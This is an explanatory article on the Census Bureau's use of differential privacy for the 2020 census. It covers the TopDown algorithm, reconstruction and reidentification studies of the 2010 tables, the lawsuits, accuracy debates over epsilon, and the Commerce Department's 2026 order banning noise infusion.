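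Differential privacy also lets an agency tell its users more about how it protects the data. The bureau has to keep the p in its p% rule secret, but an agency using differential privacy can publish its computer code, the distribution of the noise and the value of ε, as long as it does not reveal the random numbers it drew. Analysts can then account for the noise in their calculations, which they cannot do for swapping if the agency hides how many records it swapped.

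Some older methods may still have protected people well in practice. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines argues that even noise without a formal guarantee makes attacks much harder, because the attacker has to work with probabilities instead of exact equations. He notes that researchers have also analysed swapping in terms of differential privacy. But an agency using the older methods cannot say how much protection will be left after it publishes another hundred tables.

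### What lies outside the guarantee

Differential privacy limits only what people can learn from an agency's protected releases. The noise in published tables does not protect people if a thief copies the raw records, an official looks up a neighbour, or a government orders the agency to hand over its files. Bailie therefore places differential privacy under safe outputs, one of the Five Safes, and says an agency must consider the other four when it chooses ε.

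The guarantee also doesn't cover exact figures from the same records, so if an agency publishes some tables with noise and others without, the tables without noise keep all their own risks. Mistakes in the software can undo the protection too, and Near and Darais advise agencies to use well-tested programs instead of writing their own.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Critics object that differential privacy protects people against an unlikely attacker, one who knows every record in a census except one. *Differential Privacy Guarantees in Small Area Estimation* (2026) acknowledges that, because the definition assumes this worst case, an agency often has to add a great deal of noise to get a meaningful guarantee. That noise makes the statistics less accurate for readers even if the attack never happens.

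Bailie's survey example shows how absurd the result can be. An agency asks 1,500 of a country's million citizens whether they like potatoes, and estimates that 750,000 do. Differential privacy has to cover every possible dataset, including a survey of one person, whose answer would be scaled up to the whole population. At ε = 1 the noise must be large enough to hide that answer, and in Bailie's simulation the agency publishes 272,288 instead.

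The agency can avoid most of this loss by treating the sample size as public. Each answer then stands for only about 667 people, and Bailie's published figure becomes 749,516. Some of the pessimism therefore comes from protecting facts that nobody needs to hide. But agencies must choose these exceptions carefully, because the guarantee does not cover what the exact figures reveal.

The other pessimistic assumptions in differential privacy are easier to defend. Published tables stay available, so an agency that assumes attackers will know little is predicting what future attackers will know. But the worst case is a poor estimate of the present risk, and ε is not the probability that someone will be identified. An agency also needs to test realistic attacks before it can judge how much accuracy to give up.

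### Who chooses ε?

Another objection is that the theory measures protection but doesn't determine how much is enough. Near and Darais call the choice of ε an open question. Abowd and Schmutte treat it as an economic one: an agency should make its figures more accurate as long as the public values the extra accuracy more than the privacy it loses. The agency would then need to know how much people value accuracy and privacy, which is hard to measure.

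Older methods leave the same choice to the agency. Statistical theory does not determine whether a published cell must cover at least three firms or five, or how many records to swap. Officials chose those numbers and sometimes kept them secret. Differential privacy requires them to choose a number that outsiders can see and dispute.

Publishing ε may not increase trust. Bailie suggests that it might reassure people, or might frighten some of them by showing how much risk they face. Bailie also argues that an agency must revisit its choice of ε because public opinion changes.

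## The dispute over differential privacy in the 2020 census

In December 2018 the Census Bureau announced that it would protect the 2020 census with differential privacy instead of swapping, which it had used in the three previous censuses. Officials use census figures to divide seats in Congress among the states, redraw every legislative district in the country and distribute at least $675 billion of federal money a year. Demographers, redistricting experts and state governments objected that noise would spoil the figures. The dispute has continued, and it led to the Commerce Department's June 2026 ban on noise.

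### How the TopDown algorithm works

The bureau's program works down from the nation to the census block, the smallest area in its tables and often a single city block. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that produced the redistricting file, the detailed tables that states use to draw their districts.

1. The program sorts the residents of each block into cells. The redistricting tables distinguish 63 combinations of race, two ethnicities (Hispanic or not), adults from children, and eight kinds of living arrangement, so each block has 2,016 possible cells.
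2. It calculates counts for the nation, states, counties, tracts (neighbourhoods of about 4,000 people), block groups and blocks, and adds random whole numbers to them. The bureau calls the results noisy measurements.
3. It leaves a few figures exact. These include each state's total population, the number of homes in each block and the number of institutions there, such as prisons and dormitories.
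4. It finds whole, non-negative numbers for the nation that are as close as possible to the noisy measurements. It then does the same for each level below. As *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* explains, the finished figures for one level limit the next, so counties have to add up to their state.
5. It writes one artificial record for each person in the final counts, and the bureau's ordinary software makes the tables from these records.

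To illustrate the processing in the fourth step, suppose an area has 40 residents, all in block A, and the program has already fixed the area's total at 40.

| | Block A | Block B | Block C | Block D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True count | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After noise | 41 | 5 | −4 | −2 |
| After processing | 38 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The processing reduces the combined error from 12 people to 4, but it also biases the counts. An empty block can gain people but cannot lose any, so the published counts for empty blocks are too high on average, and the added people have to come from fuller blocks.

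For the redistricting file, the bureau set a budget of ρ = 2.63, with 2.56 for data on people and 0.07 for data on homes. It converted these separately into ε values of 17.14 and 2.47, with δ at one in ten billion, and added them to get 19.61. Converting the combined ρ in one step gives a lower ε, at most 18.2 by the simple formula ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ)), which slightly overstates the result.

The bureau allocated about 35% of the privacy-loss budget for data on people to state counts, 31% to block groups and only 4% to blocks. Its policy committee generally looked for the smallest budget that would meet its accuracy goals. One goal was that in areas with at least 500 people, the share of the largest racial or ethnic group should be within five percentage points of the original figure 95% of the time.

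Figures for single blocks can be absurd. In *The 2020 Census Suggests That People Live Underwater* (2022), the New York Times reporter Michael Wines described a Chicago block that consists entirely of a bend in the river but has 14 residents in the census figures. The figures show other blocks with children but no adults, because the program has no rule that children must live near an adult. The bureau advises people to combine blocks into larger areas before using the figures.

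### The bureau's argument

The bureau's case for accepting such oddities has four premises:

- An outsider can reconstruct individual records from tables like those of 2010.
- The reconstructed records reveal confidential information about identifiable people.
- The law forbids the bureau to publish tables that allow this.
- No other method protects people as well while keeping the tables accurate enough for redistricting.

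Critics have challenged every one of them.

### Can an outsider reconstruct the 2010 records?

In 2010 the bureau protected tables less strictly than individual records from the same file of 308.7 million people, because it assumed that combining people into tables made them safer. After swapping some households between areas, it published tables for individual blocks with no further protection. It considered swapping insufficient for individual records, so it released only a 10% sample, gave no location more precise than an area of 100,000 people, and made several answers less exact.

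Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tested that assumption by acting as an outside attacker. They took 34 of the census's 180 sets of tables, which gave sex, age, race and ethnicity by block or tract. They treated each published count as an equation about the people in that area, then used optimisation software to search for records that satisfied all the equations.

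Some census blocks are so small that anyone can piece together a resident's record from the published tables without software. One table shows that a block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident, who was white. A second shows that the block's white population consisted of one man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that he was not Hispanic.

Larger blocks take more work to reconstruct, but combining two of the tables gives the exact number of males and females in each of 38 age groups, which leaves only race and ethnicity to work out. For a block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama, only one set of records fits the tables. It includes one man aged 67 to 69, who is white, although 12 of his neighbours are Black. Anyone who knows his address and age can look up his race in the reconstructed file.

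The researchers also calculated how much two solutions for the same block could differ. In 70% of populated blocks, which had 97 million residents, the solutions could not differ at all, so every reconstructed record in those blocks matched the bureau's file on sex, age group, race and ethnicity. An attacker could confirm this from the public tables alone. Nationwide, a solution could be wrong about at most 20.1% of the records.

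The bureau's earlier results were weaker. In 2019 it reported that its reconstructed records matched 46% of the population exactly, or 71% allowing for a one-year error in age. A later analysis with 32 sets of tables found a single solution in 65% of blocks, home to 82.9 million people. Including two more sets of tables on race raised that number by 14.3 million, as reconstruction theory predicts.

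The attack was narrower than the 70% figure suggests. Blocks with a single solution averaged 22 residents, compared with about 114 in the others, and held only 31% of the population. The attack also recovered the swapped version of the file, so even a perfect reconstruction could put a household in the wrong place. But the bureau treated that version as confidential under its rules, and the experiment shows that a large part of it could be rebuilt from public tables.

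### Do the records reveal anything about people?

The bureau used two lists to try to put names to the records. The first combined commercial data that the bureau had bought from four companies around 2010. Only 37% of its usable records agreed with the census on the person, block, sex and age group. For the second, the bureau copied names, addresses, sexes and ages from the census itself to simulate a much better-informed attacker.

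The bureau reported in 2019 that, using the commercial data, it had correctly identified 52 million people, or 17% of the population. With the better list, the number rose to 179 million, or 58%.

Ruggles and Van Riper (2022), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the bureau had not compared these results with guesswork. They filled simulated blocks with people of random age and sex, and about 53% of these people matched a resident by chance. When they gave everyone the most common race and ethnicity in the block, about 41% matched on age, sex, race and ethnicity, not far below the bureau's 46%.

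Chance matches are common because a large block probably has at least one 34-year-old woman, and if nearly all its residents are white, "white" is a good guess for her race. The guess would be just as good if she had never answered the census, so by the standard explained in the first section, it discloses nothing about her.

Abowd and colleagues reply that Ruggles and Van Riper let several simulated people match the same resident, which inflated the rate. They also looked separately at people who were the only ones of their sex and age group in their block and whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one there. Guessing the most common race or ethnicity would always be wrong for these people. In blocks with a single solution, an attacker could infer the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million such people with 95% accuracy.

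That is about 1% of the population, far fewer than the 179 million, but it is much better evidence. Unlike most of the earlier identifications, these could not have been good guesses, because the information came from the person's own answers.

In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (2022), Muralidhar applied to the census the previous section's objection that many databases can fit the same figures. He argued that each reconstruction attaches different identities to the records, so an attacker cannot know which to believe. He and Josep Domingo-Ferrer developed this objection in *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification* (2023). The bureau later calculated that 97 million people live in blocks where only one reconstruction fits the published figures, so the objection does not apply to them. It still has some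 force for the other 212 million.

An attacker may not need a unique solution, however. In *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, Dick, Dwork and colleagues (2023) generated many reconstructions of the same data and ranked each candidate record by how often it appeared. The top-ranked records were in the real data much more often than an attacker could have predicted from general knowledge of the population. The method therefore addresses both chance matches and multiple solutions, but it does not attach names to the records.

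It is also unclear how much harm such an attack would do. An attacker who already knows someone's name, address, sex and birth date learns only their race and ethnicity, which the neighbours may already know. The bureau's researchers say they used race as an illustration and that people might care more about keeping private that they are in a same-sex marriage, have an adopted child or have more people in their home than the lease allows. That is plausible, but the researchers did not try to reconstruct households.

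No one has documented a real attack, either. Ruggles, Fitch and colleagues (2019), in *Differential Privacy and Census Data*, knew of no outsider who had ever used census tables to reveal an identified person's answers. This is weak evidence of safety, because a competent attacker would have little reason to announce success. Still, nobody has shown that the vulnerability the bureau demonstrated in the tables harmed anyone.

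### Does the law forbid such tables?

Section 9 of Title 13 prohibits any publication "whereby the data furnished by any particular establishment or individual" can be identified. Ruggles and Fitch's group argued that this provision protects people's identities, and that the Census Bureau had stretched it to cover their characteristics. On their reading, it is legal to publish data from which someone could reconstruct individual records, as long as those records have no names attached.

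The wording gives the bureau a reasonable answer, because it protects the data someone supplied from being identified. In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), the Supreme Court also refused to limit census confidentiality to respondents' identities, and held that the bureau could withhold its address lists from local governments that wanted to challenge their counts.

But the law sets no threshold for how likely an identification must be to count as a violation. Abowd and colleagues describe confidentiality failures as a matter of degree, and almost any detailed table carries some risk. The law therefore obliges the bureau to act on serious evidence of vulnerability, but it does not require differential privacy or any particular ε.

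Two lawsuits have challenged the method itself as unlawful. Alabama sued in March 2021, along with a congressman and two residents. It argued that federal law entitled states to accurate tabulations for redistricting and that the bureau planned to give them altered ones. Sixteen other states supported the suit. In June, three federal judges refused to block the method. They considered the alleged harm too speculative because the bureau had not yet released the tables. Alabama later dropped the case.

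The conservative group America First Legal backed a second suit, according to Beecher Local's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026). Two Republican youth organisations in Florida and their presidents filed it in September 2025, and Representative Byron Donalds joined later. They claimed that differential privacy and group quarters imputation had deprived Florida of two seats in Congress. The bureau had used group quarters imputation to estimate how many people lived in dormitories, nursing homes and similar places that had not supplied a count.

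The claim about noise makes little sense, because the distribution of seats in Congress depends only on state totals, which the TopDown algorithm leaves exact. The figure of two seats came instead from a nonprofit organisation, which worked out how many seats each state would have received if the bureau had corrected for people it missed or counted twice. The bureau estimates these errors through a separate survey after each census, and the 2020 survey suggested that the census had undercounted Florida by 3.48%.

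In February 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed the suit, *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Secretary of Commerce* (2026), as filed too late, without ruling on this question. The plaintiffs had four years to sue, and the bureau had published the redistricting file on 12 August 2021, so even on the most generous reading they missed the deadline by about a month.

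The plaintiffs then dropped differential privacy from the case and challenged imputation more broadly. In July 2026, the court dismissed the revised case too, this time permanently. It found that the plaintiffs had again sued too late and had not shown an injury that would entitle them to sue.

The U.S. Supreme Court docketed their appeal in August. In its *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, the Department of Justice asks the justices to uphold the dismissal. The retirees' group and students who intervened against the suit ask for the same, according to *NRF-Supported Voters Call on SCOTUS to Reject Conservative Legal Effort* (Pedroso, 2026), a press release from the foundation that pays for their case. Those filings date from October 2026, and the appeal appears to be still pending. It concerns only imputation, so neither suit will have produced a ruling on whether the noise was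 lawful.

### Would another method do as well?

Abowd and colleagues compared the 2020 system with suppression and stronger swapping, and concluded that only the 2020 system both defeated their attack and kept the tables accurate enough for redistricting. Swapping had failed in 2010 partly because the bureau aimed it at unusual households without realising how many people stood out in their blocks. To protect all of them, the bureau would have to swap so many households that the published racial make-up of neighbourhoods would change.

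Suppression can fail suddenly, because an attacker who learns one hidden figure from another source may be able to work out many more by subtraction. The TopDown paper by Abowd and colleagues contrasts this with differential privacy, whose protection weakens gradually and measurably.

Those comparisons leave out the cell key method, which the Australian Bureau of Statistics developed and several European agencies have adopted. The Office for National Statistics combined it with swapping for the 2021 census of England and Wales. The agency gives every record a permanent random number. When someone requests a table, the software adds up the random numbers for the people in each cell and uses the result to choose a small change to the cell's count from a fixed list.

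Suppose three people in a cell have the numbers 0.31, 0.85 and 0.42. These add up to 1.58, and the software keeps only the part after the decimal point, 0.58, as the key. If the listed adjustment for a count of 3 and a key of 0.58 is +1, the table shows 4. Any other request that selects the same three people will also return 4, so an attacker cannot average out the noise by asking again.

Cell keys suit agencies that let people design their own tables, because the agency does not have to plan every table in advance. But the software changes each total separately, so the rows of a table may not add up to its total. Districts built from blocks would still be fairly accurate. If the typical error in a block were 1.5 people and the errors were independent, a congressional district of 10,000 blocks and roughly 760,000 people would typically be off by about 150 people.

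The method's weakness is that an attacker could remove the noise by asking many different questions whose answers add up to the same count, as Asghar and Kaafar (2020) showed in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-Based Disclosure Control Algorithms*. An agency can limit such questions or add more noise, but the method alone does not cap how much all the tables reveal together.

The bureau therefore had good reasons to reject suppression and stronger swapping. It has not shown as convincingly that a well-designed cell key system would have been worse than differential privacy, especially if the bureau had also published fewer tables for blocks.

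### How accurate were the tables?

In the spring of 2021 the bureau tested its system on 2010 data with an ε of 12.2, which meant more noise than in the final tables. It compared the resulting errors with a simulation of ordinary census mistakes, such as missing people or counting them at the wrong address.

| Area | Average error from disclosure avoidance | Average error from counting |
|---|---|---|
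| County | 5 people | 960 people |
| Block | 3 people | 6 people |

Disclosure avoidance adds an error of only 0.04% to the population count of an average county. It has a much larger effect on the count for a block, and its error comes on top of the counting error. The bureau ran this comparison itself, and the figures cover only total population. Counts of smaller groups, such as Asian children, have larger errors relative to their size.

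*The Use of Differential Privacy for Census Data and Its Impact on Redistricting* (Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) examined the same test data and was much more critical. It found that the system tended to subtract people from racially or politically mixed voting precincts and add them to more uniform ones. Noise alone does not create this tendency, but the processing can, just as it moved people from block A to an empty block in the example above. A mixed precinct divides its residents among more small cells, and the program's adjustments do not cancel out as random errors would.

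They also warned that districts drawn to have equal populations in the noisy data would have unequal populations in the original data, which could violate the "one person, one vote" rule as courts currently interpret it. The strictest version of that rule treats differences of a few people as meaningful. Ordinary census error is far larger, so equal counts did not guarantee equal populations even without the added noise.

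Another of their tests predicted voters' race from their surnames and addresses, and predictions made with the noisy tables were about as accurate as those made with the published ones. This does not show that the protection failed, because the predictions would be just as accurate for a voter the census had missed.

Cohen and colleagues' *Census TopDown* (2022) was more reassuring. Using reconstructed Texas data, it found that the system would not prevent officials from drawing districts of acceptably equal population or hide racially polarised voting, a pattern in which racial groups consistently prefer different candidates. Lawyers often have to prove this pattern in voting rights cases, and analysts could reduce the effect of noise by giving small precincts less weight. The two studies' findings are more compatible than they appear, because the errors in individual precincts are real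 but many of them cancel when officials combine precincts into a large district.

Small places and small groups benefit least from this cancelling. *How Differential Privacy Will Affect Our Understanding of Health Disparities in the United States* (Santos-Lozada, Howard and Verdery, 2020) tested an early version of the system and found that it substantially changed the death rates of minorities outside large cities. Mueller and Santos-Lozada (2022) also found larger relative errors for rural and non-white populations. Death rates are especially sensitive to these errors because they are calculated by dividing by population. If a county has 20 Black residents and the table shows 15, their death rate appears a third higher. The bureau raised ε and changed its processing after the early tests, so these studies show which groups are most at risk but overstate the errors in the final redistricting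 file.

#### Noise, processing and undercount

Researchers could separate the errors more easily if they had the noisy measurements from before the processing. Their noise has a known size and no bias, so statisticians can allow for it. In August 2021 Dwork, the political scientist Gary King and the lawyer Ruth Greenwood asked the bureau to publish the measurements. The privacy guarantee already covers them, so releasing them would not weaken it. The bureau released the measurements in 2023, after another political scientist, Justin Phillips, sued for a set based on the 2010 census.

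Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2024) analyzed the 2010 files in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection Methods*. They found that the measurements were too noisy to use directly, particularly for Hispanic and multiracial people. Processing removed much of this noise, and the resulting tables were about as accurate as those the bureau made with swapping. The errors from either method were generally no larger than other census errors, but could be substantial in places with few people.

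This later study weakens the claim that differential privacy ruined the census. It also qualifies the complaint about processing, because processing introduces bias but makes most published figures more accurate. An analyst who wants unbiased estimates can start from the noisy measurements if they have the skill to model the error, but a town clerk who needs one population figure is better off with the processed table.

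Undercount, unlike noise, does not cancel out in larger areas. The bureau estimated from a follow-up survey that the 2020 census missed a net 3.3% of Black residents, 5% of Hispanic residents and 5.6% of American Indians living on reservations, and overcounted non-Hispanic white people by a net 1.6%. In a city of 100,000 Hispanic residents, a 5% undercount removes 5,000 people, far more than the error from noise. In a settlement of 40 people, it removes two, so an error of three from disclosure avoidance can matter more.

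### Does an ε of 19.61 guarantee anything?

Critics reasonably ask why the bureau accepted so much error in small areas for a privacy guarantee that looks almost meaningless. Terada and colleagues' figures, given in the previous section, show that the privacy-loss parameter of 19.61 overstates how much an attacker could learn.

*The 2020 United States Decennial Census Is More Private Than You (Might) Think* (Su, Su and Wang, 2024) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. The bureau had used a convenient upper limit when it added up the privacy loss from its many noisy counts. Su and colleagues tracked the losses more precisely and found that every geographic level had stronger protection than the bureau had claimed. The bureau could have reduced the variance of its noise by 15% to 25% while providing almost the same protection it had promised.

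Because variance measures squared error, those reductions would have made the typical error only about 8% to 13% smaller. More exact accounting does not make a weak privacy guarantee strong, but it gives some support to users who thought the tables were noisier than necessary.

The total also doesn't show that some facts are better protected than others. Suppose a woman had lived in a different block of the same block group. Only the block counts would change, and the bureau allocated about 4% of the privacy budget for counts of people to that level, a ρ of roughly 0.10. The formula given earlier converts this to an ε of about 3.2, which limits the change in an attacker's odds to a factor of 24, apart from the tiny allowance δ. Her race would affect counts at every geographic level, so its guarantee is much weaker.

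Abowd and colleagues offer more practical reassurance, finding that the 2020 system defeats attacks based on reconstruction. But if ε is this large, the bureau has to rely partly on tests of known attacks, as it did with older methods. The guarantee does not cover the figures the bureau left exact, such as the number of homes in each block, and Cohen and colleagues describe the system's overall privacy guarantees as "poorly understood".

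### Why users felt betrayed

In *Differential Perspectives*, boyd and Sarathy (2022) argue that better accounting would not have ended the dispute, because much of it came from a shared belief, which they call a statistical imaginary, that census tables contain exact facts about the population. Lawyers, planners and officials had built their work on this belief. Census staff knew the figures contained errors but had rarely challenged the belief, partly because the census seems more legitimate if people see it as a simple count.

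Earlier tables also contained invented and altered information. The bureau had estimated the residents of homes that never replied, and it had swapped households for three decades without revealing how many. Most users could not see these changes and felt no need to allow for them. With differential privacy, the bureau announced that it was adding errors and published the code it used.

The way the bureau introduced the system made the shock worse. In 2019 it ran the new program on the 2010 census and released the results so that users could compare them with the published tables. Users treated the old tables as the truth and every difference as damage, although the old tables already contained errors from swapping and counting, and the comparison could not show how large those errors were. Some of the damage was real, and the bureau used the complaints to improve the program.

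For boyd and Sarathy, the conflict was therefore about trust and authority as well as accuracy. The bureau's computer scientists expected openness about the noise to reassure people, since anyone could check the method and account for its errors. Many data users instead took it as an admission that the bureau was publishing false numbers. A demographer who had spent years defending census figures to local officials had to explain why the published data showed 14 residents on a block in the Chicago River.

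## Who decides between accuracy and confidentiality

Part of the anger over the 2020 census was about who had chosen between accuracy and confidentiality. Senior staff at the Census Bureau decided how much error, or noise, to add to the figures that states use to draw districts, and no elected official had to approve their decision. In June 2026 the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes the bureau, took over part of that decision by banning noise from the bureau's products.

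### A policy choice and a technical choice

In the example of the village with one resident over 65, the agency has to decide how confident a stranger can be allowed to become that she receives income support, and how much detail about the village is worth that risk. Calculation alone cannot settle this, because the answer depends on how much people value her privacy compared with the table. Once someone has set the limit, finding the method that stays within it and loses the least information is a technical problem for statisticians, and some answers to it are wrong.

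Michael Hawes, a bureau statistician, drew this distinction at a public session on the order in Boston on 2 August 2026. According to Hart, who was in the audience, Hawes called finding the balance "inherently a policy decision". Hart objected that the bureau had long presented the choice of ε as technical, although it determines how much risk the public bears.

In practice the two decisions overlap. Noise adds error to the figures for every place, whereas suppression leaves most figures exact and removes others, usually those for small places. An official who represents a rural county therefore has reason to care which method the bureau uses. To set a sensible limit, officials also need technical advice on which attacks are possible and how much each level of protection would reduce accuracy.

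### How the bureau chose the 2020 settings

The Census Bureau left the choice between accuracy and confidentiality to its Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, a group of its own senior executives. The Disclosure Review Board supports this committee in protecting confidential data, according to *Legacy Techniques and Current Research in Disclosure Avoidance*. Differential privacy gave the committee finer control than earlier methods had. The bureau explains in a brief on the 2020 census that it could add less noise to particular statistics where users needed more accuracy.

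Before the committee decided, the bureau published its code and several rounds of demonstration data, made by running the code on the 2010 census. Users told the bureau which figures were too inaccurate for their work. The last round, in April 2021, used an ε of 12.2. After a month of comments, the committee raised ε to 19.61.

This was much more open than the bureau's earlier practice, when users never learned how many households it swapped. But users were commenting mainly on how to apply differential privacy, which the bureau had announced in 2018, before it published the first demonstration data. The bureau's executives still made the final decision, and they had to answer for both the method and its results.

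### What the Commerce Department ordered

Department Administrative Order 216-26 took effect on 4 June 2026. Its text, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), covers the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. It makes "accurate and objective information" a primary objective and ranks the methods that the two agencies may use:

- Coarsening is the preferred method for every product.
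- Suppression is a last resort. The agencies may use it only if the law prohibits coarsening, or if coarsening would "substantially defeat the accuracy or usability" of the product.
- Noise infusion is forbidden in all products.

The order does not weaken the confidentiality laws, and one clause rules out any interpretation that would conflict with them. George Cook, the bureau's acting director, confirmed at the Boston session that its reading of Title 13 had not changed. According to Jarosz and colleagues, he said the law forbids publishing information that would let someone re-identify people, including through reconstruction. If the bureau meets that standard without noise, it will have to remove detail from the tables that noise used to protect.

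The order has no provision for cases where neither permitted method is enough. The bureau can withhold most tables, but federal law requires it to give the states population figures for redistricting. It could meet that duty with much less detail than it published in 2020.

The directors of the two agencies must carry out the order with the department's lawyers, and the laws that apply to each product must be evaluated before its release. The text cites no study of how noise has affected accuracy.

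### How the bureau interprets the ban

The order defines noise infusion as modifying a dataset by "adding random values, or noise, to certain entries". Swapping exchanges existing values rather than adding new ones, but the bureau bans it too. Michael Lachanski, a deputy director, explained in Boston that statisticians and the bureau itself had classed swapping as noise for about 20 years, and that it changes confidential records.

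The bureau also bars synthetic data as the final protection for a public product, but allows the uses described in the section on disclosure review, as well as simulation and statistical models for small areas. It permits probabilistic rounding on the grounds that this leaves the underlying records intact.

That reason does not clearly distinguish the methods, because the 2020 system also left the confidential records unchanged and added random numbers to counts made from them. Probabilistic rounding also involves chance, and a reader cannot tell which way the bureau rounded a figure. But with rounding, the reader knows the largest possible error. This makes the figure easier to explain, but does not by itself make it more accurate.

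The ban applies only to new products, so the 2020 census tables stand. The bureau can also keep basing its population estimates on those tables, although they contain noise. Research from the restricted data centres remains exempt if it carries the usual disclaimer.

Another exception comes from the bureau's contracts with states. Its Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics programme uses state unemployment-insurance files to publish figures on jobs and workers. About a dozen states supply their files only if the bureau adds noise. Because the bureau treats the programme as a single product, it will keep adding noise to all of it until those agreements change.

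### The argument for the order

Cook described the order as "a fairly blunt statement" that the bureau will publish "more or less what it's collected". Supporters of the order argue that noise changes figures in ways officials struggle to explain. A mayor who learns that the bureau deliberately altered her town's population may reasonably wonder what else it altered. A range or a blank would at least have shown her what was missing.

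The dispute over the 2020 census supports part of this argument, because many data users lost confidence in the figures. There is much less evidence about the wider public. Jarosz and colleagues report that officials in Boston offered anecdotes but no solid research. Beth Jarosz is not neutral, since she helped draft the Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census* (2021) and is vice president of a data users' association that has criticised the order. But Hart mentions no such research either, though his account is friendlier to the officials. He heads the Data Foundation, which says in *Department of Commerce’s Order on Disclosure Avoidance (DAO 216-26)* (2026) that it takes no position on whether the order should stand.

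Whether the order will make statistics more accurate, as claimed, depends on how people use them. Suppose 100 villages each have two residents who receive income support. If the agency rounds to the nearest five, it publishes 0 for every village, and a planner who adds up the figures gets 0 instead of 200. With Laplace noise at ε = 1, each figure would be off by about 1 on average. The errors would mostly cancel, and the planner's total would be within about 28 of the truth in 95% of cases, provided the agency left negative figures as they were.

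The agency could avoid the planner's problem by publishing an exact total for the 100 villages, but only if it knew in advance which villages she wanted to combine. *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), from APDU, the association Jarosz helps to lead, is therefore right that the order does not guarantee more accurate data. But merging areas does give more accurate figures than adding noise for someone who needs only the merged total.

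Supporters also argue that elected governments are entitled to set priorities. Census figures affect political representation and public spending, so someone answerable to voters can reasonably decide how much accuracy to trade for privacy. This argument doesn't depend on evidence about noise. It justifies telling the bureau to put accuracy first, but at least three speakers in Boston objected that it doesn't justify having politicians choose the statistical method.

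### The argument against it

Banning a method cannot give an agency more options. The bureau could already use coarsening and suppression wherever they worked best, and Desfontaines argues that banning noise leaves the underlying trade-offs in place. In their joint *Statement on Commerce’s Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), the Population Association of America and four other research and data organisations predict that the ban will lead to less privacy, less usable data or both.

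That prediction assumes the bureau had been choosing its methods sensibly. Someone who thinks it added too much noise to the census could welcome a restriction there, but the order also covers economic products. *A New Threat to Economic Data*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, gives the example of the Quarterly Workforce Indicators. These show hiring, departures and earnings by industry and place, and by workers' age, sex, race and education. Adding noise lets the bureau publish them in such detail.

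Officials accept that small communities are likely to lose information. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* quotes notes from the Boston session, where an unnamed official called small groups "the ones who get hurt the most by disclosure avoidance". Supporters of the order can point out that noise distorts small counts most, though opponents can reply that the permitted methods may remove those counts altogether.

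Critics also warn that the order will make reconstruction easier, because an attacker can combine exact totals as in the brewery example. The bureau's experiment on the 2010 tables is good evidence that this works at scale, although those tables contained swapped records. Brookings' *What's the noise?* adds that advances in computing and AI have made such attacks easier. The added risk will depend on how much detail the bureau removes. If it keeps too many of its familiar tables, it could expose people without anyone noticing for years.

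The complaint about procedure is well founded, because the department put the order into effect immediately, without inviting public comment. It was not required to, since the usual consultation rules do not cover internal orders. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) reports no known earlier case of a department restricting its agencies' methods in this way.

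Federal law gives statistical agencies some independence from their parent departments. The order cites the provision that makes each agency responsible for adopting practices that ensure confidentiality and accuracy, "as enabled by the head of the parent agency". A regulation called the Public Trust Rule sets out how agencies and their parent departments should deal with each other. Critics can argue that a department does not enable an agency's work by forbidding its methods. The department can answer that it has only set a priority, but this is hard to reconcile with a ban that applies even where noise would give more accurate results.

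The charge that the order was politically motivated is the least certain. According to Talking Points Memo, right-wing groups, including some associated with White House budget director Russell Vought and deputy chief of staff Stephen Miller, had long campaigned against the bureau's methods. Officials in Boston said that the budget office had repeatedly raised concerns about noise, but denied that the order had a political aim. The groups' campaign does not show why the department acted, and they could have sincerely objected to the method.

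### What has happened since

The order first disrupted the American Community Survey, which covers more than 40 topics, such as income, commuting and health insurance. The Census Bureau noted in October 2026 that the survey is the only source of local estimates for most of them. On 4 August the bureau said it could not yet give a release date for the 2025 figures because it was assessing the order's effect, according to the Insights Association's *IA Raises Concerns About Indefinite Delay of ACS Data*. In September more than 100 organisations signed a letter from The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, urging the department to resolve the delay.

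The bureau published the figures on 29 October, compared with the first half of September in each of the three previous years. *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), by the Connecticut data organisation CTData, compared a sample of tables containing small groups with those from the previous four years. It found "no conclusive evidence" that less information was available.

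This is reassuring about the larger areas, but those were always the easiest to protect. The main tables cover only places with at least 65,000 residents, and a small supplementary set covers places with at least 20,000. CTData checked what the bureau had published but did not test how well the tables protected people's confidentiality.

Estimates for smaller places combine five years of answers. On 4 December the Census Bureau said it was working towards a January 2027 release for the 2021–2025 figures, and gave no reason for the timing. Those figures will be only a partial test of the order, because the bureau protected four of the five years of data with its old methods. The first five-year release made entirely under the new rules will cover 2025–2029.

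The bureau has used noise to avoid withholding many local figures in County Business Patterns, which gives the number of businesses and their employment and payroll by industry and county. In August it was still looking for an alternative to noise and was considering tiered access, which would reserve more detailed figures for approved users. Without noise, the bureau may publish only a broad range, or nothing, where one firm dominates an industry in a county. It may also withhold other figures that readers could use to calculate the missing one.

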